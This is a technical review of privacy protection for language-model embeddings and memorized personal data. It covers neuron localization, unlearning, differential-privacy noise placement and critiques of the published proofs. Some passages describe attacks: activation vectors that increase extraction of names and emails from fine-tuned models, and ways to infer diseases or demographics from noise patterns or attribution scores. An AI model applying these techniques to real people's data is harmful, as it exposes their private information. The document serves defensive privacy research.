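Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization methods by planting information in known neurons. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used each method to select the same number of neurons, and counted how many of these were neurons they had trained.

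| Method | Found when 1% held the sentence | Found when 0.1% held it |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.3–20.5% | 13.8–53.5% |
| Learned mask | 29.7–49.5% | 46.4–56.4% |
| Random choice | 1% | 0.1% |

Across four language models, IG did far better than chance but usually missed most of the neurons. The learned mask, which uses the same hard concrete distribution as the standard version of SPARSE, beat IG significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons. Tsai and colleagues treat IG as perfect knowledge of the sensitive dimensions, which is hard to justify given these results. IG's advantage over the mask in SPARSE may therefore come from access to the attacker's model rather than from locating those dimensions better.

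Chang and colleagues suggest that the mask does better because it learns about many neurons at once. Switching neurons off one at a time, which is effectively DEPN's printed formula, worked about as well as IG. But the effects of single neurons didn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

They also tested text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, whose true location is unknown. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons that IG ranked highest for a passage lowered the accuracy of recalling it by 32.3 percentage points, and accuracy on other memorised passages by 4.9 points. Removing the neurons selected with the mask lowered them by 57.7 and 14.7 points, and removing random neurons lowered each by 0.2 points. Random removal had a much larger effect in DEPN, perhaps because exposure is sensitive to small changes in rank that leave the most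 probable word the same.

The damage to other passages followed a pattern. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons that the mask selected for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses. Either the mask is imprecise or the model stores related passages in shared neurons.

### What later work confirmed and overturned

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data on a larger scale. They divided invented people into six groups and trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters so that each group's data changed only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for making a model forget and checked whether these changed the weights that held the data. They measured the probability that a weight from the set holding the data shows more sign of editing than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

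For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that knew the right weights in advance scored 0.915. The two suppressed the addresses almost equally well, even though the existing method had changed weights nearly at random. None of the methods used IG, but MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to edit, also scored close to chance.

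The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models again on other people's data and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten address. All the existing methods leaked some of the addresses, and the method with advance knowledge leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, it did no better than the best existing method. Precise localisation therefore seems to help information stay forgotten, at least for some kinds of data.

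*SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes another experiment in which editing random regions of a model worked as well as editing regions chosen by localisation. This fits the results for email addresses before retraining.

Newer work confirms that attribution scores carry some information about which dimensions hold sensitive information, and that knowing the true dimensions can be valuable. It also shows that a drop in leakage doesn't prove the scores identified the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues explain that a second attribution method can't resolve this, because comparing two methods only shows whether they agree.

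### SPARSE's evidence for privacy neurons

The p-value of 1.30 × 10⁻²¹ in SPARSE's pilot study comes from a circular comparison, because Tsai and colleagues chose the top and bottom tenths of dimensions by their scores and then compared those same scores. Random numbers give a similar result. When the top 77 of 768 random numbers are paired with the bottom 77, every top number exceeds its partner, and an exact version of the same test gives a p-value of about 1.3 × 10⁻²³.

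A fair version of the experiment would choose the groups using half of the sentences, compare them on the other half, and include a control that deletes harmless words from the same sentences. The printed formula for the scores is also flawed because it takes the largest difference over every pairing of a sentence that contains sensitive words with one that doesn't, even when the two are unrelated.

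Their test of spillover between words is better evidence. They learned a mask for one word at a time, added noise at ε = 10, and measured how much leakage fell for that word, words with similar meanings, and other words.

| Category | Protected word | Similar words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 76.2% | 46.2% | 11.7% |
| Months | 72.5% | 42.8% | 12.6% |
| Cities | 70.2% | 39.8% | 14.7% |
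| Countries | 64.3% | 36.2% | 29.1% |
| Gender | 61.0% | 40.5% | 18.3% |

Noise on arbitrary dimensions should affect all three groups about equally, unless some words are easier to hide than others. The consistent order in the table therefore suggests the masks found dimensions related to the protected words. The effect was strongest for weekdays, where leakage of the protected word fell more than six times as much as leakage of other words. It was weakest for countries, where similar words gained only slightly more protection than unrelated ones.

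The table has no results for uniform noise or for noise on random dimensions. On STS12, uniform noise at the same ε reduced leakage of sensitive words by 63%, which is within the table's range for protected words. The mask's main advantage may therefore be that it affects other words less, though the comparison is rough because the words differ.

Tsai and colleagues consider the spillover useful because a user who lists one weekday gets some protection for the rest. The spillover also means that the noise falls on dimensions that encode something the weekdays share. Hiding which weekday a text mentions requires noise on the dimensions that distinguish Monday from Tuesday, which may not be the same ones.

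### Leakage along directions

Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, looked for directions, instead of single neurons, that increase leakage of personally identifiable information (PII). They generated 200,000 texts from a language model and used automatic tools to mark the names, email addresses and phone numbers in them. For each layer, they then learned one vector to maximize the probability of the marked items when added to the model's internal vector for the first token. Each vector can use every coordinate and is the same for all prompts.

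The experiments used three models fine-tuned on two collections of emails. Adding the vectors to an existing extraction attack increased the number of personal data items exposed in 15 of 18 cases for one attack and 12 of 18 for another. The largest gain was in real names recovered from Llama-3-8B, which rose from 38,411 to 51,810. For emails in Phi-2, a single vector at the lowest layer worked about as well as vectors at every layer.

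Subtracting the vectors reduced leakage. In GPT-Neo, a small model, the number of names from the Enron emails that simple sampling recovered fell 16%, from 21,651 to 18,089. A stronger attack recovered almost nothing from that model after the subtraction, but the subtraction had also degraded the text the attack produced.

These results show that a direction can control leakage across many prompts, which DEPN's neurons didn't do well. Marchyok and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with single neurons or examine whether a few coordinates dominate the vectors, so single neurons might work as well. The vectors make a model more likely to write personal data in general. They probably don't store anyone's details, because they worked even when most of the marked items weren't in the training data. The equivalent experiment for a text embedding would be to look for a direction that reveals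 a secret in the text.

### A sound test of localisation

Antverg and Belinkov came closest to the test that a defender needs, but they studied neither IG nor sentence embeddings. For a 768-dimensional embedding and a secret with two equally common values, such as a patient's sex, the test could go as follows:

1. Divide the texts into three groups, one for computing scores, one for training attackers and one for testing them. Average the absolute IG scores over the scoring group and fix the ranking.
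2. Select the 77 highest-scoring dimensions, the 77 lowest-scoring ones and 99 random sets of 77. High-scoring dimensions may simply vary more than others, so choose some further random sets whose variance matches that of the top set.
3. Add the same total amount of noise to one set at a time and measure the original attacker's accuracy.
4. Train new attackers on each noisy version, including at least one of a different type from the model that supplied the scores.
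5. Repeat with smaller and larger sets, and with the probeless ranking in place of IG. If the difference between two averages finds the dimensions equally well, IG isn't worth its extra cost.

The random sets provide a significance test. If IG were no better than random selection, the top set would have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all 99 random sets.

The table shows how to read the results, assuming that noise on random sets barely affects either the original attacker or the new ones.

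| Original attacker, noise on top set | New attacker, same noise | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The top set holds information that these attackers can't find elsewhere |
| Fails | Succeeds | The original attacker used the top set, but enough information remains |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The scores don't identify dimensions where this noise matters |

Destroying the top-scoring dimensions and then training a new attacker can clearly show whether those dimensions held the information. Suppose the average embeddings for men and women differ by three standard deviations along a direction spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and the remaining variation is normal and equal in every direction. The best possible attacker is right 93.3% of the time. After noise destroys any 77 dimensions, an attacker trained on the noised embeddings can still be right 92.3% of the time. If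 the top 77 dimensions held the whole difference instead, destroying them would reduce every attacker to 50% accuracy.

If new attackers keep succeeding, the defender can look for a direction in the embedding space that carries the sensitive information. One way is to train a linear classifier, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until new attackers do no better than chance.

The defender can also test IG by planting a secret in the embeddings. For a random half of the texts, the defender adds a small fixed shift to 77 chosen dimensions, then trains an attack model to detect the shift and checks how many of the 77 IG finds. The defender then repeats the test with a shift of the same total length spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If IG still points to a small set, that set reflects which dimensions the attack model relies on, not where the secret is.

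## Experiments that take the scores from a task model

A defender who can't tell which dimensions of an embedding carry a secret can reverse the rule of SPARSE-WB by computing the scores for the task model and adding the least noise to the dimensions with high scores. Any protection then has to come from the amount of noise, because the scores contain no information about secrets.

### The Adaptive Laplace Mechanism

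In *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism*, Phan, Wu and colleagues (2017) applied an early version of this rule to image classifiers trained on private pictures. They wanted to release a trained model without revealing whether any particular picture was in its training data. That goal differs from hiding the contents of an embedding, but they also had to decide where to put the noise.

They scored pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to input value times weight. The pixel scores add up to the output. For a linear model without a constant term, a pixel's relevance is its value times its weight, which is also its integrated gradients (IG) score with a zero baseline.

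Phan and colleagues averaged each pixel's relevance over the training pictures and added noise to the averages, because computing them uses private data. They then divided a privacy budget $\varepsilon_2$ among the $d$ pixels. If $\bar R_j$ is the noisy average relevance of pixel $j$, that pixel gets the budget

$$\varepsilon_j=\varepsilon_2\,\frac{d\,|\bar R_j|}{\sum_k|\bar R_k|}$$

and Laplace noise with a size proportional to $1/\varepsilon_j$.

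Their experiments include the right control, which adds equal noise to every pixel. With a total budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 90.2% with relevance-guided noise, 88.5% with equal noise, and 82.1% with an existing method that adds noise during training. The relevance scores therefore account for 1.7 of the 8.1 percentage points by which guided noise beat the existing method. Averaged over all budgets, guided noise beat equal noise by 2% on MNIST and by 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

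The guided version performs better even though it adds more noise in total. Suppose one of two pixels is three times as relevant as the other. Their budgets are 1.5 and 0.5 times the equal share, so their noise is 0.67 and 2 times as large as it would be with equal budgets. The sum of squared noise sizes rises from 2 to 4.4. SPARSE, by contrast, keeps this sum fixed.

The method as printed also mishandles negative relevance. Before averaging, it rescales each picture's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, if three pixels have relevances of 0.6, 0 and −0.4, their scores become 1, 0.4 and 0. The third pixel then gets a smaller budget than the second, even though the third strongly lowers the output and the second has no effect.

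A more general problem is that this rule should use gradients rather than attributions. Suppose a task model computes $5x_1+x_2$, the input is (0, 3) and the baseline is zero. The IG scores are 0 and 3, so the rule would put most of the noise on the first dimension, where it disturbs the output five times as much as equal noise on the second. The first score is zero only because that dimension equals its baseline. To protect a task from noise, the defender needs to know how fast the output changes when a dimension moves, which is the gradient, regardless of how far the dimension is from its baseline.

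### Directions instead of dimensions

Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, use gradients and drop the restriction to single dimensions. The Jacobian is a table of gradients with one row for each output of the task model and one column for each embedding dimension.

Adding noise along chosen directions, rather than to individual dimensions, can help. If a task model computes $x_1+x_2$, both dimensions matter equally, so any method that ranks dimensions has to treat them the same. But adding a random number to $x_1$ and subtracting the same number from $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so any amount of noise can be added along the direction (1, −1) without affecting the task.

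The method needs a public task model and public sample data. It works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian $J_i$ at each of $N$ public samples and form the matrix $\Omega=\frac1N\sum_i J_i^{\top}J_i$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $\Omega$. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\gamma_k$ is the average squared sensitivity of the task model's outputs to movement along direction $k$.
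3. Choose a noise size for each direction proportional to $\gamma_k^{-1/3}$, up to a cap for directions that barely matter.
4. Rotate the private embedding onto these directions and divide each coordinate by its noise size, which stretches the directions the task needs.
5. Shrink the result if its length, measured as the sum of absolute coordinates, exceeds a limit $\rho$.
6. Add ordinary noise, calibrated to that limit.
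7. Undo the stretching and the rotation.

The last step shrinks the noise along the important directions and enlarges it along the others. The limit in step 5 is essential because stretching the embedding also increases how far apart two embeddings can be, and the noise has to grow to match. Ha and colleagues explain that without the limit, the important directions would have as much noise as before and the unimportant ones would have far more.

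The exponent in step 3 comes from minimising the noise in the output while holding the sum of the inverse noise sizes fixed. Suppose a linear model has weights 8 and 1, and the defender divides a budget of 2 between the two dimensions, with each dimension's noise size equal to one over its share. The best split is proportional to the weights raised to the power of two thirds, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1. This is less extreme than the 8 to 1 ratio from a split in proportion to the weights.

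| Way of dividing the budget | Budgets | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 65 |
| In proportion to the weights | 1.78 and 0.22 | 40.5 |
| In proportion to the weights to the power ⅔ | 1.6 and 0.4 | 31.25 |

The main experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificially damaged pictures, at the strongest level of brightness distortion. A public network turned each picture into 64 numbers, which a small neural network used to classify the picture. Without noise, its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Ha and colleagues reshaped Laplace noise and the noise from PrivUnit2, a mechanism that releases a random direction biased towards the embedding's own. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

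| Budget ε | Laplace | Laplace, reshaped | PrivUnit2 | PrivUnit2, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 37.5 |
| 7.5 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 29.3 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 24.2 | 36.2 | 58.4 |

At ε = 7.5, reshaping adds about 8 percentage points with Laplace noise and 20 with PrivUnit2. The classifier with Laplace noise is still of little practical use because it is wrong four times out of five. The privacy guarantee is also weak at this ε, since an attacker's odds can rise from even to about 1,800 to 1.

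Ha and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. These are the accuracies at ε = 10:

| Version | Laplace | PrivUnit2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| Stretching and length limit, but no reshaping of the noise | 14.5 | 51.2 |
| Length limit only | 12.8 | 36.2 |
| Full method, directions of greatest variation in the data | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Full method, random directions | 10.1 | 10.4 |

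The random directions are close to the shuffled-score control that SPARSE lacked, and accuracy falls to chance with them. Where the noise goes clearly matters for the task, and placing it badly is worse than spreading it equally. For PrivUnit2, though, about two thirds of the improvement over the length limit alone remains when the noise isn't reshaped, so much of the benefit comes from applying the limit after stretching. The ablation doesn't test scaling each original dimension by its own sensitivity, which would show how much the rotation adds.

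The gains are larger in a simpler experiment, where a linear model predicts a London household's electricity use from the previous 16 days. The model has one output, so only one of the 16 directions affects the prediction. At ε = 1, reshaping reduces the typical error with Laplace noise from 8.82 to 0.54 kWh per half-hour, compared with 0.07 without noise.

When the task is this narrow, however, the user may not need to release an embedding. The method assumes that the classifier is public, so a user could run it on their own device and send only the answer. To satisfy ε-local differential privacy with ten categories, the user would send the classifier's answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+9)$ and otherwise one of the other nine at random. At ε = 5, the accuracy on the same pictures would be about 79%, compared with 37.5% for the best result in the table. A noisy embedding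 is worth the loss of accuracy only if the recipient needs it for something the user can't compute in advance, such as a search with unknown queries. But noise shaped for one task may make the embedding useless for another.

### A per-dimension method for factory data

*Feature-Aware Anisotropic Local Differential Privacy for Utility-Preserving Graph Representation Learning* (Islam, Tushar and colleagues, 2026) uses heat images and process readings from a machine that builds titanium parts by melting metal powder with a laser. Manufacturers would like to pool data on which parts develop pores, but the images can reveal their production settings. Islam and colleagues turn each image and its readings into an embedding and add noise to it before sharing it.

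They keep the original dimensions. They briefly train a linear classifier to detect pores and take the average absolute weight on dimension $j$ as its importance $q_j$. They then divide the budget:

$$\varepsilon_j=\varepsilon\,\frac{(q_j+\eta)^{\beta}}{\sum_k (q_k+\eta)^{\beta}}.$$

The small constant $\eta$ ensures that every dimension gets some budget, and $\beta$ controls how uneven the division is. Using weights avoids the baseline problem, because a weight measures how strongly noise in that dimension disturbs the classifier. But two dimensions that matter only through their sum still look equally important, so the method can't find the direction in which noise leaves that sum unchanged.

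Islam and colleagues report that the system keeps 81.5% of its noise-free performance at ε = 4. At ε = 2, it finds 76.2% of the porous spots. Only 70 of the 1,564 images are porous, and a fifth of the data went into the test set. The test set therefore has about 14 porous images, and each one changes the detection rate by about seven percentage points.

The printed noise formula of Islam and colleagues raises a larger doubt, because it adds more noise to every dimension, including the most important one, than the ordinary Gaussian mechanism would. It sets the Gaussian noise in each dimension as if the whole embedding's maximum change could occur in that dimension alone, then gives the dimension only a share of ε. But the length limit applies to the embedding as a whole, so the maximum change can't occur in every dimension at once. The ordinary mechanism accounts for this and uses the full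 ε for the embedding. With 100 equally important dimensions, the formula adds over 100 times as much noise to each as the ordinary mechanism would. A fair test would compare the method with the ordinary mechanism, not with a version that gives each dimension an equal share of ε.

They also cite a rank correlation of −0.81 between importance and noise as evidence that the placement explains the gains. The formula makes noise fall whenever importance rises, so the correlation should be exactly −1 if both quantities come from it. The correlation only checks that the program adds less noise to dimensions with higher importance scores, and can't show that the scores identify the right dimensions.

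### Dividing a budget among words

Attribution scores can also be used to set how much noise each word gets. In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) gave every document a fixed budget and divided it among the words in six ways, one of which used IG. They then applied the usual noise-and-nearest-word procedure to each word or short phrase.

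They tested the six divisions with five ways of cutting text into phrases, on two sets of reviews and at three budgets, for 180 combinations. They measured usefulness by combining sentiment classification with similarity to the original text. They measured privacy by counting surviving names and other identifiers and by testing whether a classifier could still infer the author's gender (Trustpilot reviews) or identity (Yelp reviews). The overall measure, relative gain, is the share of usefulness kept minus the share of privacy risk remaining, so unchanged text scores 0.

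The first column of figures below averages the reported relative gains over both datasets and all three budgets. The second shows how well a classifier trained on original Yelp reviews identifies who wrote altered ones at the middle budget, as a score out of 100. The same classifier scores 94.4 on unaltered reviews.

| How the budget was divided | Average relative gain | Author identification |
|---|---|---|
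| YAKE, a statistical keyword finder | 0.219 | 73.4 |
| Information content, based on word rarity | 0.211 | 32.2 |
| Equally | 0.208 | 30.8 |
| BERT's attention weights | 0.204 | 30.4 |
| IG | 0.198 | 30.7 |
| KeyBERT, a keyword finder based on embeddings | 0.187 | 31.5 |

IG came fifth of six and did worse than an equal division in five of the six combinations of dataset and budget. The gap is small and may be due to chance. Of the 25 pairs of methods that differed significantly, KeyBERT was the worse method in 21. YAKE came first, but it kept the reviews useful partly by leaving much more of the author's style intact. On Yelp, the sentiment classifier scored exactly 48.1 in every run with IG at the two lower budgets. It had probably learned to label every review the same way, so those comparisons show little about how well IG preserves sentiment.

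These scores also probably didn't measure anything relevant. Meisenbacher and colleagues averaged BERT's final vectors over all the tokens, summed the coordinates of the result, applied IG to that sum, and took the L2 norm of each token's scores. They didn't compute the scores for a sentiment classifier or an attack model.

The sum of the coordinates has no obvious meaning. BERT's last step normalizes each token's vector so that its coordinates average zero, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. If the learned factors were all equal, the coordinates would add up to the same total for every text, and IG would give every word a score of zero. The total varies only because the factors differ, and nothing in BERT's training makes that variation depend on how private a word is or how much it matters for sentiment.

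It is also unclear whether words with higher IG scores get more noise or less. Meisenbacher and colleagues aim to give important words a smaller budget and therefore more noise, and they invert KeyBERT's scores for this reason. They don't describe inverting the IG scores. Without that step, the words with the highest IG scores would get the least noise, which is the opposite of the aim. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against IG. For a better test, researchers could use IG to explain the output of the sentiment classifier, or of the classifier that identifies the author, and state whether higher scores increase or reduce the noise.

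### Scoring sensitivity and importance separately

A single score can't distinguish a word's importance to the task from its importance to an attacker. *STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. It treats a word as sensitive if automatic tools label it as a person, place, organisation or identifying number, and as important to the task if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the user's question is at least 0.5. A name's importance to the task therefore depends on the question.

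This gives four groups of words, and a larger budget means less noise:

| | Important to the task | Unimportant to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 1 |
| Not sensitive | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are the relative budgets that Tian and colleagues propose. They chose the ratio to illustrate the ordering and don't claim it is the best. All five settings in their main results table keep this order, but none uses the exact ratio.

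The noise changes only the direction of a word's embedding. A program draws a random direction, which tends to lie closer to the original or farther from it depending on the budget, and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest in angle. Tian and colleagues tested this on question answering, review ratings and news topics. They report that dividing the budget by group preserves more usefulness than giving every word the same budget, especially when budgets are small. But some of their variants add noise to only one, two or three of the groups, and usefulness falls steadily as more groups receive noise. Part of the advantage therefore comes from adding noise to fewer words rather than from dividing the same noise better.

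The results for question answering suggest that the most useful settings may protect very little. As the budgets increase, the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones rises from 0.39 to 0.83, close to the 0.84 without noise. At the highest setting, even the most protected group has a budget of 250. In 768 dimensions, a direction drawn with that budget has an average cosine of about 0.30 with the original, while the cosine with an unrelated direction typically has a magnitude of around 0.04. If the words' embeddings were roughly perpendicular, a search through 30,000 of them would almost always return the original word. Answers to factual questions are often names, places and numbers, so the model may answer well because the sensitive words remain unchanged.

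### When the task needs the secret

The attack-guided and task-guided rules conflict on the words that STAMP groups as both sensitive and important. The same conflict can occur within a single embedding dimension.

Suppose each patient record has a two-dimensional embedding. The first dimension, $x_1$, is 1 if the patient has diabetes and −1 otherwise. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for women and −1 for men. All four combinations are equally common. A search engine ranks records by $3x_1+x_2$ for a query about diabetes in women. The defender can add normally distributed noise with a total variance of 2.

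The attack-guided rule puts all the noise on the dimension the attacker uses. In this example, the task-guided rule divides the noise variance in inverse proportion to the search engine's weights, which gives 0.5 to the first dimension and 1.5 to the second. The table shows the best possible attacker's accuracy and the variance of the error in the search score.

| Secret | Placement of the noise | Attacker's accuracy | Search error |
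|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Equal | 84% | 10 |
| Sex | Attack-guided | 76% | 2 |
| Sex | Task-guided | 79% | 6 |
| Diabetes | Equal | 84% | 10 |
| Diabetes | Attack-guided | 76% | 18 |
| Diabetes | Task-guided | 92% | 6 |

If the secret is the patient's sex, both rules beat equal noise on both measures, because the search engine relies mainly on the other dimension. If the secret is diabetes, each rule improves one measure but worsens the other. The task-guided rule makes the attacker more accurate than equal noise does, even though its scores describe the search engine perfectly.

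Better scores can't remove the conflict between privacy and the task. If an embedding lets a search engine pick out patients with diabetes, anyone who receives the embedding can run the same search. STAMP's intermediate budget for words that are both sensitive and important reflects a decision about how much privacy to give up for the task. The defender has to make that decision, because the scores don't determine it.

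In real embeddings, the task and the secret may overlap only partly. Suppose again that the average embeddings of two groups, here patients with and without a disease, differ by three standard deviations, so that the best attacker is right 93% of the time. If the task model uses only one direction, the defender can add unlimited noise in every perpendicular direction without affecting the task. When the difference between the patients lies at 60 degrees to the task's direction, half of that difference remains after the noise is added, and the attacker is still right 77% of the time. The noise reduces the attacker to guessing at 90 degrees and gives no protection at 0 degrees.

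## What privacy guarantee remains when noise follows the scores

The experiments so far measured protection against particular attacks. A differential privacy guarantee covers every attack, so a defender would want one for score-guided noise. Tsai and colleagues prove a guarantee for SPARSE and call it comparable to that of uniform noise. Their proof holds when the defender fixes the noise matrix in advance. But the comparison with uniform noise is much weaker than it sounds, and the proof may not cover SPARSE-WB at all.

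### The proof

The proof follows the one for uniform noise, with $\lVert z\rVert_M=\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$ in place of the ordinary length. The noise has density $C\,e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_M}$, where the constant $C$ depends only on $\Sigma$ and ε. It therefore cancels when we compare how probable the same output $y$ is under two embeddings $x$ and $x'$:

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}=e^{\varepsilon\left(\lVert y-x'\rVert_M-\lVert y-x\rVert_M\right)}\le e^{\varepsilon\lVert x-x'\rVert_M}.$$

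The last step is again the triangle inequality. This is metric local differential privacy with $\lVert x-x'\rVert_M$ as the distance.

For SPARSE, $\Sigma$ has the entries $m_i+\delta$ on its diagonal, so the distance between two embeddings that differ by $v$ is

$$\lVert v\rVert_M=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{v_i^2}{m_i+\delta}}.$$

A small mask value makes a difference in that dimension count as a long distance, and metric privacy allows an attacker to tell distant inputs apart. The theorem therefore holds for any mask, even a bad one. But a bad mask changes which texts count as similar, and the theorem guarantees little privacy for texts that the mask places far apart.

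### How far the guarantee can weaken

To relate this distance to the ordinary one, Tsai and colleagues use two facts about $\Sigma$. Its diagonal entries add up to $n$, so none can exceed $n$, and none falls below some constant $c$. It follows that

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt n}\le\lVert v\rVert_M\le\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt c}.$$

Multiplying by ε gives matching bounds on the exponent in the guarantee. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms offer the same protection up to constants that don't depend on the data.

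But the constants are large. With 768 dimensions, $\sqrt n$ is about 28. The smallest possible entry is δ, or $10^{-6}$, so $1/\sqrt c$ is 1,000. At the same ε, the exponent can be 28 times smaller or 1,000 times larger than under uniform noise.

Suppose again that a mask sets 77 of 768 dimensions to 1 and the rest to 0, and that ε is 10. Two embeddings differ by 0.1 in a single dimension. The table shows what happens in that dimension.

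| Noise | Typical size of the noise | Limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8 | $e^{1}$, or 2.7 |
| SPARSE, mask value 1 | 8.8 | $e^{0.32}$, or 1.4 |
| SPARSE, mask value 0 | 0.0028 | $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$ |

A limit of $e^{1000}$ is a worst case, but an attacker choosing between the two embeddings in this example can easily tell which is correct, because the difference of 0.1 is 36 times the typical noise. Tsai and colleagues don't report how many entries of their trained masks are zero, but their formula produces an exact zero whenever $\log\alpha_i$ falls below about −2.4, and the training penalty is designed to lower $\log\alpha_i$.

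Real texts differ in many dimensions at once, so the guarantee depends on very accurate scores. With the same mask, SPARSE's limit is tighter than that of uniform noise only if less than about a millionth of the squared distance between two embeddings lies in the 691 unprotected dimensions. For two embeddings 0.1 apart, if a ten-thousandth of the squared distance lies in those dimensions, the limit rises from $e^1$ to $e^{10}$, which is a weaker guarantee than uniform noise gives. If the difference is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the limit is about $e^{950}$.

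Lowering ε can restore the limit of uniform noise for every pair of embeddings, but it cancels the savings. Write $\varepsilon'$ for the lower budget. For a difference in dimension $i$ alone, SPARSE matches uniform noise with budget ε only if

$$\frac{\sqrt{m_i+\delta}}{\varepsilon'}\ge\frac1\varepsilon.$$

The left side is proportional to SPARSE's noise in that dimension, and the right side is proportional to the uniform noise by the same factor. Every dimension would therefore get at least as much noise as under the uniform mechanism. The Mahalanobis mechanism can reduce noise in a dimension only by protecting differences in that dimension less, which is acceptable if those differences reveal nothing private. The theorem cannot establish that they reveal nothing private, so the defender has to show it by other means.

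### A floor under the noise

Xu and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for their version of the mechanism and also called the noise scales comparable. They have a better claim to the word, because they blend their matrix with uniform noise, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\lambda\Sigma+(1-\lambda)I$, where λ is between 0 and 1. Uniform noise then supplies a floor in every direction, and the exponent can grow by a factor of at most

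$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda c+1-\lambda}}.$$

With λ = ½, this factor is at most 1.41, so a limit of $e^1$ can rise to at most $e^{1.41}$, or about 4.1. The floor disappears only at λ = 1.

The floor preserved most of the intended effect. At ε = 10, a word stayed unchanged in 69 of 100 draws with uniform noise, 30 with fully stretched noise, and 40 with an equal blend, which therefore kept nearly three quarters of the reduction. These figures measure word replacement rather than attacks on sentence embeddings, but they suggest that a defender may not need extreme differences in noise.

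SPARSE could use the same blend. With the 77-dimension mask and λ = ½, the protected dimensions would get 2.3 times the uniform noise instead of 3.2, and the others 0.71 times instead of a thousandth. The embeddings would become less useful, because most dimensions would again carry substantial noise. Tsai and colleagues didn't test a floor higher than $10^{-6}$, so the size of that loss is unknown.

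### When the noise pattern depends on the text

The proof needs the same $\Sigma$ for both texts. Integrated gradients scores depend on the embedding, so a defender who scores each text separately uses a different matrix for each. Write $\Sigma$ and $C$ for the text with embedding $x$, and $\Sigma'$ and $C'$ for the other. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}=\frac{C}{C'}\;e^{\varepsilon\left(\lVert y-x'\rVert_{\Sigma'}-\lVert y-x\rVert_{\Sigma}\right)}.$$

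The constants may no longer cancel, and the triangle inequality doesn't apply because the two lengths use different matrices. The ratio can't be bounded another way either. If the matrices differ but have the same total, some dimension gets more noise under $\Sigma$ than under $\Sigma'$. As $y$ moves away along that dimension, the exponent grows without limit, so no finite multiple of the distance between the embeddings can cap it, even if the embeddings are almost the same.

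An attacker can exploit this without removing any noise. Suppose the scores put the noise on one set of 77 dimensions for notes that mention diabetes and on a different set for notes that mention asthma. With embeddings of length 1 and ε = 10, the released numbers are typically about 9 in the noisy dimensions and 0.04 elsewhere. Anyone who knows how the defender computes the scores can see which set is noisy and tell which disease the note mentions.

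Much subtler patterns also reveal the text, because the attacker can pool evidence from hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the noise variance for diabetes is 10% above average in the first 384 dimensions and 10% below in the rest, and the reverse for asthma. The attacker squares the released numbers and checks which half has the larger total. If the noise is much larger than the embedding, this identifies the disease about 97% of the time. A smaller ε doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise everywhere and leaves the pattern intact.

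### What published scores reveal

Releasing the scores themselves would be worse. For a linear attack model with known weights $w_i$ and baseline $x'$, anyone can turn the formula around and compute

$$x_i=x'_i+\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{w_i}$$

for every dimension with a nonzero weight. The scores then reveal the original embedding exactly in all the dimensions the model uses.

For deeper models, the evidence comes from tables of personal data, not from embeddings. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained classifiers to guess people's race and sex from attribution scores alone. The scores were computed for neural networks that predicted income, reoffending, credit card approval and law-school grades. On the reoffending data, where race was one of the network's inputs, the classifiers could guess race almost perfectly from IG scores.

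The table shows how much the results for sex depend on whether the network sees the attribute. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive guesses that are correct with the share of actual positives found. The last column is the score for labelling everyone positive, which requires no information.

| Data | Sex given to the network | Sex withheld | Everyone labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
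| Census income | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Law school | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

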